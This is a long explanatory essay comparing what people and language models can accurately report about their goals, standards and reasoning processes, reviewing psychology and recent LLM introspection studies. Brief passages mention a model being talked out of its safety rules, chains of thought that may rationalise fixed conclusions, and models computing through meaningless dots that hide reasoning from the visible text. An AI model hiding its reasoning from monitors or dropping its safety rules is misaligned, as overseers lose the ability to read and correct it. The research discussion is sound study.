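# Human and AI self-knowledge: what people and language models can report about their goals, standards and processes

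## What a person or a language model can know about itself

Self-knowledge, in psychology and the philosophy of mind, is what a person knows about her own mind, including what she wants and believes and why she did what she did. In the past few years, researchers have begun to ask the same questions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which describe their own aims and methods as fluently as people do. A fluent description is little evidence of self-knowledge, because both people and models give confident but mistaken accounts of themselves, though they may be mistaken about different things.

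### One choice, four levels

Suppose a woman views a dozen flats to rent and takes a small, quiet one on a side street. When asked what she was looking for, she answers at once that she wanted somewhere she could afford within walking distance of work. When asked what decided it, she says that quiet mattered more to her than space, though she hesitates over how much more. It is harder for her to say how she got from those preferences to this flat. She may have compared every flat on every point, or she may have ruled out the ones on busy roads and taken the cheapest of the rest, and a week later she may not be able to tell which. She can't say anything about what her neurons were doing.

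Her answers concern four things. A *goal* is the outcome a person or system is trying to bring about, in her case an affordable home near work. An *evaluative standard* is what somebody counts for or against an option, and how much. An *operation* is a step or procedure for pursuing a goal or reaching a judgment, such as striking out the noisy flats. A *low-level mechanism* is the computation, in a brain or an artificial network, that carries out the operation.

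When people explain how they weighed up a decision, they may be describing their standards, their operations or both, so experimenters have to ask about the two separately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose a hundred times between two homes that differed in nine features, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had counted (its attribute weight, which belongs with standards) and what rule they had used to turn the weights into a choice (the choice method, which belongs with operations). A person could correctly report that traffic bothered her twice as much as a poor kitchen and still be wrong about having added everything up.

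The standard a person professes can also differ from the one that guides her choices. The woman may sincerely believe that space comes first, yet give it up for quiet every time she decides. The definition above refers to the standard that guides her choices, so a sincere statement of her values can still be an inaccurate report of it.

### The suspected contrast

The best-known claim about the limits of human self-knowledge comes from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have no access at all to the mental processes that produce their judgments. They accepted that a person knows more than any observer about her own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans. They borrowed an example from the psychologist George Miller. When people are asked for their mother's maiden name, the answer appears immediately, but when asked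 how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it came to them. One acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson insisted that he did know, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But he had mistaken an intermediate result for the process itself, since, as Nisbett and Wilson remarked, he still hadn't explained how his uncle's surname came to mind.

Some people suspect that language models show the reverse pattern. They think a model can often describe adequately the steps it took on a task, but that its statements about what it values, or why it preferred one answer to another, have little basis.

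The hypothesis is that people report their goals and standards more accurately than their operations and mechanisms, while language models report operational details more accurately than goals and standards. Each claim compares levels within one kind of subject, so the claim about models could be true even if models were worse than people at reporting everything. Either claim could also be false while the other is true. For example, if people turned out to describe their choice methods very well, the claim about people would be weaker, but the claim about models would not be affected.

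Nisbett and Wilson's division does not match the distinction between human goals, standards and processes neatly. Much of what they called process was the influence of some factor on a judgment, and a person's standards are close to being the factors that influence their judgments and how much weight each one has. Their argument therefore supports human knowledge of goals more clearly than human knowledge of standards.

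### Where a self-report comes from

When the woman says she chose the flat for its quiet, she may have felt drawn to the quiet and be reporting that feeling. A self-report that draws on the state it describes is *introspection*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes it as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states that is generally thought to be unavailable to others. It also notes that no simple definition is widely accepted.

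She could also infer the same thing from her own behaviour. She notices that she has never booked a viewing on a main road and concludes that noise must bother her. A friend with the same facts could draw the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues compare this kind of inference to working out that a song must be playing in your head because you have been humming it, rather than hearing it there.

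Or she may be relying on general beliefs about people rather than on any fact about her in particular. She would reason that most people dislike traffic noise and this flat is quiet, so that was presumably her reason.

Self-reports based on inference or general belief can be true. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which stockbrokers stated how heavily they relied on indicators such as a share's earnings ratio, and their statements corresponded at least partly to the weights that researchers recovered from their actual judgments. Memory of their training is enough to explain whatever accuracy these reports had, without any insight into their own standards. Brokers are taught how much each indicator ought to count, so they could probably have given the same weights before judging a single share, and those weights might have described other brokers equally well.

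The same sources also produce *confabulation*, a sincere-seeming account of one's reasons or states that does not match what happened. A person who infers her reasons from what is plausible will be right only when the real cause was a plausible one, and being wrong may feel the same to her as being right.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, explains that nobody writes the model's rules by hand. In pre-training, an algorithm shows the network billions or trillions of examples, most of them text that people wrote, and adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further on chosen examples to give it a particular skill or manner,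 including the way it talks about itself.

When a language model runs, software cuts the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns the tokens into numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them layer by layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The *context window* is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's instructions, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier words. Many current models also write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the answer and becomes part of the context window like any other text.

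*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) points out that this arrangement leads a model given another model's conversation history to continue as though it had been the speaker all along. If asked why it gave an earlier answer, it would explain a decision it never made. But a model can use more than the words in its context window. The network computes activations for every token it processes, and later steps can draw on them, so an internal state could influence a report about that state. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens and for which states.

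Another difficulty is that people have written a great deal about their inner lives, and a model trained on this text can produce the same sort of prose about itself. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5, a Google model, for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it had written it. The description ran from brainstorming to revision and included the statement that it had "read the poem aloud several times". The model had no means of reading aloud, though a human poet might well have done so.

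The three sources of self-report also apply to models, with small changes. Access would mean that an activation pattern shapes the report from inside the network. Inference would mean that the model draws conclusions from its own earlier output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that infers from its unusual recent replies that a user has talked it out of its safety rules. General belief is what the model has learned about AI systems in training. When a model calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard network design), the statement is accurate, but Lindsey observes that the model may produce it only because it was part of the training, without inspecting anything. A network with a different design would make the same statement, falsely, if it were fine-tuned on that sentence.

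When models predict their own behaviour, they currently appear to rely heavily on general beliefs about AI systems. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared their predictions with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the correlation was 0.28 when models were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when other models' predictions about themselves were used to predict a given model's behaviour. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies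 were their own. The study tested only predictions of behaviour, so it leaves open whether a model can report a state it is in when asked.

### Three meanings of "operational details"

A person's operations are mental steps, but a model's "operational details" can mean facts about the system, the visible record of its work, or its hidden computation. The part of the hypothesis about models means something different in each case.

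Models are bad at reporting facts about themselves, such as their speed and settings, when those facts are specific to a particular run. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how long each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the work. The median estimate from GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, was about six times the true duration, and that of its predecessor, GPT-4o, was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses were not reliably related to the real times. Asking afterwards did not help, and GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. The models had learned from text how long such tasks take people, but their own speed depends on hardware and network delays that don't appear in the context window. If a developer added a clock reading to the context, the model might be able to use it to answer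 correctly.

Research on temperature gives a similar result, but its interpretation is disputed. Comșa and Shanahan found that Gemini could sometimes tell whether its temperature was high or low by writing a sentence and judging how wild it was. They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature causes the report by way of the sentence. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer has not introspected it. They asked four models for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at settings across the temperature range. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, and a model judging its own sentence did no better than a different model judging it. Song and colleagues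 have the stronger argument, because the models relied on a belief about which kinds of sentence go with which temperature, and the instruction to be "crazy" was enough to mislead them.

The visible record is everything the model has written or done that remains in its context window: the chain of thought, the commands it ran, the files it changed. A model can report these accurately just by reading and summarising them. If the model half is true in this sense, that is useful to know, since people increasingly rely on such summaries, but it would be little evidence of self-knowledge. The comparison with people would also be uneven, because the woman with the flat has no transcript of her deliberation to consult. Some goals are in the window too, so a model that correctly states its goal may just be repeating the user's request.

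The hidden computation is what the network does between reading the text and producing the next token. It includes the model's operations and the low-level mechanisms that carry them out. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes billions of computations behind every word, most of which its own researchers cannot yet interpret. It also leaves open whether a written chain of thought gives the steps that led to an answer or a plausible argument for a conclusion already fixed, so a chain of thought is an uncertain guide to what the network computed. The claim about models compares them with people on equal terms only when it refers to this hidden computation, and in that sense it is a bold claim.

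### Why a report needs something to check it against

Around the start of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about whether thoughts can occur without sensory imagery. Both sides considered the question empirical, but they had only introspection as evidence and no outside check on it, so the argument became what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a "my introspection against yours" standoff. Researchers now treat introspective reports as data and compare them with evidence from behaviour or the brain.

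Evidence for checking self-reports is much easier to get at some levels than at others. A clock can show how long a task took, and a log can show which commands a model ran. Researchers can estimate attribute weights from a long series of choices. Goals and attitudes are harder to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no practical measure of a person's attitudes that philosophers generally accept as overriding her own word. This favours people in the comparison with models, because a report can hardly be found wrong when it is the standard for its own accuracy. Some of people's apparent skill at knowing their goals may come from this.

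Checking a self-report against an independently established truth is not enough either, if the subject could have guessed that truth from evidence available to an outsider. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which a model learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its own activations. Others had interpreted the model's success as introspection. But simple classifiers that received only the input words, as represented before the model's first layer, predicted such labels at least as well. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, so that they could no longer be inferred from the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. To be convincing, a test must therefore also show that the subject is more accurate than an outsider who has the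 same evidence, an advantage that philosophers call privileged access.

Researchers can check self-reports in several ways. Some introduce a cause of the behaviour themselves, or secretly swap the option a person picked, and then ask for reasons. Others compare the weight that people or models say they give each factor in a choice with the weight inferred from their choices, or ask how someone carried out a skill or calculation and check the answer against the procedure actually used. Researchers can also compare stated goals and values with later behaviour, and a model's account of finished work with the log. Surgeons can intervene in a brain, and engineers in a network's activations, and ask what the person or model notices.

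## Theories of why some mental facts are easier to report than others

Tests like these can show which self-reports are accurate, but explaining why people might report their goals more or less accurately than their mental operations requires a theory of how they produce those reports. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several. In all of these theories, people have little access to the fine detail of their own thinking, but the theories differ sharply on how much access people have to their goals.

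### Reporting what one attended to

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report what they attended to while doing a task and have to infer the rest. In their model, short-term memory (now often called working memory) holds what a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once, and the person can put those items into words directly. Some of them also pass into long-term memory, where the person may find them later or retrieve something similar by mistake.

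Ericsson and Simon use mental arithmetic as an example. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head at various moments holds the 7, a carried 3 and the intermediate product 315 in short-term memory, so she can report them. Someone who adds 3 and 4 simply remembers that the answer is 7, so she has no intermediate step to report. Ericsson and Simon expected short-term memory to register steps that last a second or two. Recognising a face or retrieving a fact is much faster and leaves only its result there, and neural activity leaves nothing.

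As people practise a skill, they can report less of how they do it. Ericsson and Simon compared this to compiling a computer program, which means translating it in advance into instructions the machine can run directly. The compiled program typically runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate results can no longer be inspected. In a 1935 experiment they discuss, people solved a long series of anagrams that all scrambled the letters in the same simple way. They came to favour answers that fitted the pattern without noticing it. When the scrambling was more complicated, people did notice the pattern.

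The theory therefore distinguishes what a person attended to from what she didn't, and either category can include both goals and operations. A goal that is guiding someone's thoughts is in short-term memory, so she can report it. But Ericsson and Simon also warned that in many activities people may not have access to their motives and reasons. The woman choosing a flat can say that she wanted to live near work if she had this in mind during her search. If she also wanted to impress her sister but never thought about it, then according to the theory she has no special knowledge of that wish.

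Standards are harder to report than the goals she had in mind. She probably never worked out at the time how much quiet counted over a dozen viewings, so she would have to do it when asked. Ericsson and Simon distrusted general questions for this reason. They preferred to ask what a person remembered of one occasion, straight afterwards and without suggesting an answer. In one study they cite, a boy had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the signals he had been using successfully.

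Ericsson and Simon thought that most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from questions of the wrong kind. For example, a participant can't remember why she behaved differently from people in another group, because she never made the comparison. With better questions, reports and behaviour can agree closely. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that people follow a rule they have just stated, but not that they know how they arrived at it.

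The theory could easily become circular, since a defender could explain any failure to report something by supposing that the person never attended to it. Ericsson and Simon responded by analysing the task first. For example, anyone who multiplies 17 by 45 by the usual method must produce some intermediate product, so researchers can predict what people should be able to report before asking them.

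### Describing an act by its purpose

Any act has many true descriptions. A man may be moving his fingers, typing a sentence, writing a letter and applying for a job, doing each by doing the one before it. In *What Do People Think They're Doing?* (1987), the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner argued that people usually have one such description in mind and use it to guide what they are doing. People tend to move towards the most purposeful description they can sustain, and fall back on a more detailed one when the act goes badly. For instance, people who drank coffee from a heavy, awkward cup were more inclined to describe what they were doing as lifting and swallowing than people with an ordinary cup, who thought more in terms of getting some energy.

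This fits the idea of hierarchical control, in which a higher level of the mind sets a target and lower levels determine how to reach it. Psychologists have tested this idea with typing and reaching. For example, a practised driver thinks about getting home and works the pedals without attending to them. Both ideas predict the human half of the contrast, but only for skills a person has mastered, since a learner can say a good deal about how she works the clutch.

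Vallacher and Wegner's theory gives only limited support to the idea that people report their goals accurately. It concerns how a person describes her action to herself, and that description may not match the outcome that motivates her. It also implies that someone absorbed in the details of an action has no firm idea of her larger purpose, and so will readily accept one that other people suggest. She could then sincerely report a goal that she didn't have when she began.

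### Knowing an intention by forming it

Some philosophers think people know their own intentions in a different way, because they decide what to intend. The classic source is Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which introduced the term "non-observational knowledge" for several kinds of knowledge, including what people know about some of their own movements. When your leg jerks as you fall asleep, you know without looking that it moved, but you can learn the cause only by observation. When you cross the room to open a window, you also know why you are moving without having to observe it. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces the idea to Wittgenstein's remarks on how people know the position of their limbs, which Anscombe extended to intentions.

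Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the man's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. An intention is like the shopping list because it helps bring about the action it describes. Anscombe used a phrase from Thomas Aquinas for this sort of knowledge, calling it "the cause of what it understands".

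Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Many philosophers have thought this confused or simply false, as Newstead (2009) recounts in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*. A man who believes he is painting a wall yellow may have picked up the wrong tin, and he can find that out only by looking. Newstead defends Anscombe by stressing that this knowledge is practical, in that it guides the action instead of recording it. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on the closing sections of Anscombe's book, concedes more to the critics, arguing that a person doesn't strictly have to know she is doing something in order to do it. Anscombe's claim is most secure when limited to what the painter intends, since he has to look to know the colour of the wall.

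Richard Moran developed a related view in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If you ask a man whether he believes it will rain, he thinks about the weather, not about himself. If you ask what he intends to do tonight, he can answer by making up his mind. Moran contrasts this with someone who learns from a therapist that she resents her brother. She may accept the evidence, but if she can find nothing in her brother's conduct to resent, she knows about her resentment only as another person might.

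Agential accounts explain why it seems odd to correct someone about her own plans. They don't give her the same authority about her mental operations, since nobody decides how to retrieve a name from memory. Her authority about her standards is partial. If she decides that space matters most, she knows what she is now committed to, but the decision doesn't tell her what motivated her past choices, and she may not follow it in her next one. The agential view therefore predicts that people know their current intentions well and their motives and habits much less well. A test that treats all of these as "goals" will mix what people know well with what they know poorly.

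### Reading one's own mind as one reads other people's

In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argued that people have introspective access to their sensations, mental images and inner speech, but not to attitudes such as beliefs, desires and intentions. He argued that they work out their own attitudes through mindreading, the ability they use to infer what other people think and want from what those people say and do. On this account, when the woman hears herself think "I could sleep here", she interprets this as a sign that she wants the flat, much as a friend would if she had said it aloud, but so quickly that she doesn't notice herself interpreting.

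On this theory, people know their goals in the same way as they know any other attitude, but they may still report them well. The woman has more evidence than her friend, who can't hear her inner speech. That speech probably contains many remarks about what she wants and few about how her memory works, so she could still report her goals better than her mental operations. Her advantage should shrink, though, when an observer can see most of the same evidence, and she should make the same mistakes as the observer when that evidence is misleading.

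Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, examines Carruthers's claims that the theory leaves few existing findings unexplained and makes new predictions. The theory explains confabulation well, but confabulation is also compatible with a rival theory on which people mostly interpret themselves and have a second, internal route to some of their attitudes. Testing which theory is right would require an observer who shared the person's inner speech and imagery. No experimenter can arrange this with a person, but something close to it is possible with a language model.

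### Applying the theories to a language model

A language model's chain of thought is the obvious counterpart of working memory in Ericsson and Simon's theory. A model that multiplies 17 by 45 in writing may write down 315 (7 × 45), use it in the next line and report it afterwards. The network's computation between one token and the next resembles a compiled program, since only the result is written down. The model has one advantage over a person, because its written steps don't fade after a few seconds.

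A model's written reasoning resembles thinking aloud only to a limited extent. Ericsson and Simon held that people who think aloud voice what they would have attended to anyway, so talking may slow them down but doesn't change how they reach the answer. When a model writes a step, that step becomes input to everything that follows, which is more like doing a sum on paper. The text also omits some of what the model uses. Researchers have trained models to solve problems while writing strings of meaningless dots, so useful computation can continue over many tokens without appearing in the text. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, we would expect accurate reports of the steps a model had to write down, but would have no reason to expect accurate reports of the rest.

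Vallacher and Wegner's theory is harder to apply to language models. As people get better at a skill, they stop thinking about the details and attend to the purpose. A model editing a file has both the user's request and its own commands in its context window, however skilled it is. It may still tend to describe its work by its purpose, but probably because it learned from the descriptions of people, who usually describe their work that way.

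The agential view gives some support to the idea that a model can know the goals it announces during a task. If a model writes that it will fix a program without changing the tests, the sentence stays in the context window and makes the model more likely to leave the tests alone. The statement is then partly the cause of what it describes, as Anscombe's account requires. A researcher could check this by deleting or reversing the sentence and watching what the model does. But the model may announce a different plan when given the same request again, and it may depart from either plan without treating this as a mistake. The agential view doesn't support model knowledge of tendencies built in by training, because the model never decided on them. Blandfort and Pawar asked about such tendencies, which may be one reason the models' predictions were so poor.

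People and models may be able to discover tendencies they never decided on by imagining what they would choose. A comment on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people learn something about their values by imagining themselves in the trolley problem, where they must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A model could likewise work out what it would choose and report that. This would tell it about its standards one case at a time, and only if it would choose the same way in a real case, which is doubtful for people too.

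Carruthers's theory is the easiest to apply to language models. A model has learned much about how minds work from human writing, and it can apply this knowledge to its own output. A chain of thought that the developer hides from users would correspond roughly to inner speech. If a model has no other source of self-knowledge, an equally capable observer that reads the hidden text should be able to describe the model as well as the model describes itself.

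A language model can describe itself whether or not it has access to its own states and processes, because its training text is full of people describing themselves. For this reason, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) warns against taking signs of self-awareness at face value. Examining its own activations would seldom help a network predict what other authors wrote next, so by default a model will give the answer a person might plausibly give, with clear purposes and a tidy series of steps, as Gemini did with its elephant poem. Fine-tuning probably changes what a model says about its goals and values more than what it says about its operations, since developers probably care much more about how it describes its values than how it describes adding numbers.

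### Could a model introspect better than a person?

In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that language models may genuinely be able to introspect, and may even do so more reliably than people. They consider and reject five objections, some of which are much weaker than others.

A language model might learn to describe its own states as a child does, if those states can influence its words. A child learns words such as "want" and "remember" from other people and then applies them to herself, although nobody tells her what she is thinking at each moment. This comparison addresses the objection that training data contain no direct route to self-knowledge, since nobody had described this particular model's states before it existed. Another objection is answered by the fact that a fixed mechanism can track a changing state, as a thermometer does. The objection is that a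 model's knowledge is static while mental states change, but only the connections in a trained network are fixed, and its activations change with every token.

Two more objections concern how training affects what a model says about itself. The first is that models often deny having inner experience. These denials are weak evidence either way, because developers can train a model to deny it or to affirm it. The more serious objection is that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer, distorts self-reports. Developers could reward accuracy instead, but only where they can check the answer, which is difficult for goals and values. The objection therefore still largely applies to reports about them.

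The last of the five theories is that models mimic language without understanding it. Mimicry explains many self-reports well, but a model that mimics can also have access to its own internal states. An experiment has to change an internal state while keeping the input text the same to show whether that state affects the report.

Cappelen and Dever's positive argument is that models' processing power and skill with patterns may give them a better theory of mind than people have. This seems to support less than they want, because a better theory of mind would help a model interpret another system's behaviour as much as its own. The model would be making more accurate inferences, which would count as introspection only if Carruthers is right that people also know their own attitudes through interpretation. A theory learned from human minds may also fit a network badly.

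In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues the opposite. She first argues that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists through it, whereas a model has only a written record of the conversation, which it rereads at each step. She draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who observes that different data centres may process successive parts of one conversation. She compares a model's first-person statements to a fictional character's diary, which can be very detailed even though nobody lived the life it describes.

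The best reply to Zakharova's argument, which she acknowledges, is that a subject might exist for only a moment and still introspect during it. The written record is also less external than she suggests, because the same network processing the same text produces much the same activations wherever the computer is, and an outsider with only the text lacks those activations. Her argument is stronger against reports of long-term goals than against reports of current computations, because only a long-term goal has to belong to something that lasts long enough to pursue it.

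Her second argument is that introspection seems to rule out mistaking someone else's mental state for one's own. I can be wrong about whether I'm hungry, but, as the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker put it, I can't find that someone is hungry and wonder whether it is me. A model that estimates its temperature from a sentence could make the same estimate from a sentence it didn't write. Zakharova suggested testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output. In Song and colleagues' comparison they did not, as she would expect.

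This objection to the temperature experiment is convincing, but it doesn't apply to reports that rest on something other than public text. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second letter of a word it would give, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, even when the second was generally more capable. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and the training didn't carry over to more complex ones. This is some evidence that a model can use information about itself that an observer lacks, though the model may have worked out its answer and reported a feature of it without representing any state as its own.

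Zakharova also argues that some philosophers define introspection so broadly that it includes ordinary self-regulation. On their definition, a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She replies that a smart heating system also monitors its own states, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone. Defenders can answer that a heating system has no mental states to monitor. Zakharova responds that the mechanism could be identical in both cases, so the definition leaves out whatever makes introspection special. She is right that self-monitoring alone is not enough for introspection. But if a heating system or a language model could report its own states accurately and from the inside, that would still be worth knowing, whatever we call the ability.

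### Four predictions for language models

The theories and the dispute lead to four different expectations about what models can report.

This comparison set out to test the suspected *reverse profile*. Ericsson and Simon's theory supports it best, if a model's steps pass through a workspace it can consult while its standards remain spread across the network and never appear there. That argument works for written steps, but the bolder claim that models can also accurately report hidden computation has little theoretical support, because none of the theories gives a reason to expect it.

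A model might instead *copy the human profile* from its training text. It would then state its purposes confidently and describe its operations the way people describe theirs, even the ones it carries out quite differently. Or it might have *no access at any level*. Its reports could still be accurate, but only where an observer with the same evidence would do equally well.

Finally, a model might have *access only where training rewards it*. For example, developers reward models for admitting that they don't know an answer, and a network could learn to do this by using an internal sign of uncertainty. That wouldn't necessarily help the model report its goals or how it does arithmetic. Binder and colleagues' finding that self-prediction improved on simple tasks but did not generalize to others fits this theory fairly well.

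| Prediction | Goals and standards | Operations and mechanisms | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse profile | Weak access | Better access | The model beats an observer on its hidden steps but not on what drives its choices |
| Human profile copied from text | Confident, human-sounding reports | Human methods, even where the network uses others | Reports stay the same when researchers change the goal or method but not the text |
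| No access at any level | No better than an observer | No better than an observer | An observer with the same evidence always does as well |
| Access only where training rewards it | Depends on training | Depends on training | Accuracy follows what the model was trained to report, whatever the level |

A model can copy what people say about themselves and also have no access to its own processes, since copying is about what the model says, not where its information comes from. The two theories predict different errors. A model that copies people should make recognisably human mistakes about itself, while a model without access might just as easily repeat a correct technical description of how networks operate.

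## Experiments that plant a cause or swap a choice and then ask for reasons

To find out whether people can say why they did something, a researcher needs to know the reason without asking them. One solution is to supply the reason by changing something about the situation, check that the change affects what people do, and then ask them to explain what they did. Another is to let people choose between options, secretly hand them the one they rejected, and ask why they picked it. Psychologists developed both methods for people, and researchers have recently tried them on language models.

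### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known example by accident. While running what looked like a consumer survey in shops, they tried without success to manipulate the smell of the clothes on display, but noticed that the position of the clothes affected which ones people chose. In one version, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

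People explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer questions about their reasons by looking for a plausible cause, not by examining what went on in their minds. They imagined a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and used private information only to check that his six worst enemies hadn't come.

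Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the interviewers asked about the wrong thing, an argument they credit to Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. The shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. A shopper might have preferred each new pair as long as it was no worse than the one before. Since the pairs were identical, she would have ended up with the last. Position would have affected her choice only by setting the order in which she looked, so she could honestly say that she chose on quality and deny that position was a factor. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one flat a day for four days and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

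This is a good objection, but the shoppers' explanations are still incomplete. If Newell and Shanks are right, quality was the shopper's standard, and her operation was to compare each pair with the previous one and choose the later pair in a tie. Quality alone can't explain why she preferred one of four identical pairs. She reported her standard and left out the operation, as we would expect from the human half of the contrast. But the interviewers never asked how she had compared the stockings, so we don't know whether she could have told them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that researchers have treated the causes of a mental process as the process itself. A shopper might be aware that she was working her way along the row without realising that this favoured the pair at the end.

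Another difficulty is that the experimenters knew the cause only for the group, not for each person. Even if position had no effect, about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Word pairs of this kind raised the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. But about half of the students who gave a related answer would have given it anyway, and for some of them their mother's detergent may well have been the real reason.

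When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. These reports didn't show much insight either. No student reported an influence for some words, while for others, up to 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson's best evidence about mental operations came from an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone was stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When Maier asked how they got the idea, people said things like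 "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord. Even these reports are doubtful, because when Maier first showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, all of them said that it had helped and the real hint had not. Maier's experiment is more convincing than the stocking study because the real hint had a large, immediate effect. Still, although people failed to report where the idea came from, they could presumably describe the steps that followed, which were to tie on a weight, set it swinging and catch it. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this difference.

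### Do observers do just as well?

Nisbett and Wilson's other main claim was that people explain their own judgments no better than an observer could. Their evidence was an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee during her interview or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then said how much each of these five factors had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file answered the same questions from a one-line description of each factor.

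Participants reported very accurately what affected their judgments of intelligence. Their reports correlated at 0.94 with the effects the experimenters measured, but the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. Participants' reports were inaccurate for the other three ratings, with correlations of 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for likeability, and the observers did about as badly. The two groups also largely agreed, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both were drawing on the same general beliefs. Most people know that good grades suggest intelligence, but few suspect that expecting to meet a stranger will make them like her more.

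Smith and Miller reanalysed the results and concluded that the data showed clear evidence of access to mental processes. They argued that Nisbett and his colleagues had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies, and that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. Each correlation compares averages for just five factors, which is very little data. The averages also hide the people whose self-knowledge would be easiest to detect. A woman who was unusual in distrusting attractive applicants, and knew it, would describe her own judgment better than any observer could, but the experimenters would have averaged her answers with everyone else's.

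Agreement between participants and observers is also weak evidence that participants lack access to their own mental processes, since a participant may know the answer while an observer guesses it correctly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the comparison confounded. They also suspected that participants had responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

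Newell and Shanks cite three later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did, and they consider Nisbett and Wilson's claim far too strong. That seems right, because the job applicant experiment is good evidence that people share mistaken beliefs about what affects their judgments, but it doesn't show that they have no privileged access to their standards.

### Labels that change a model's verdict

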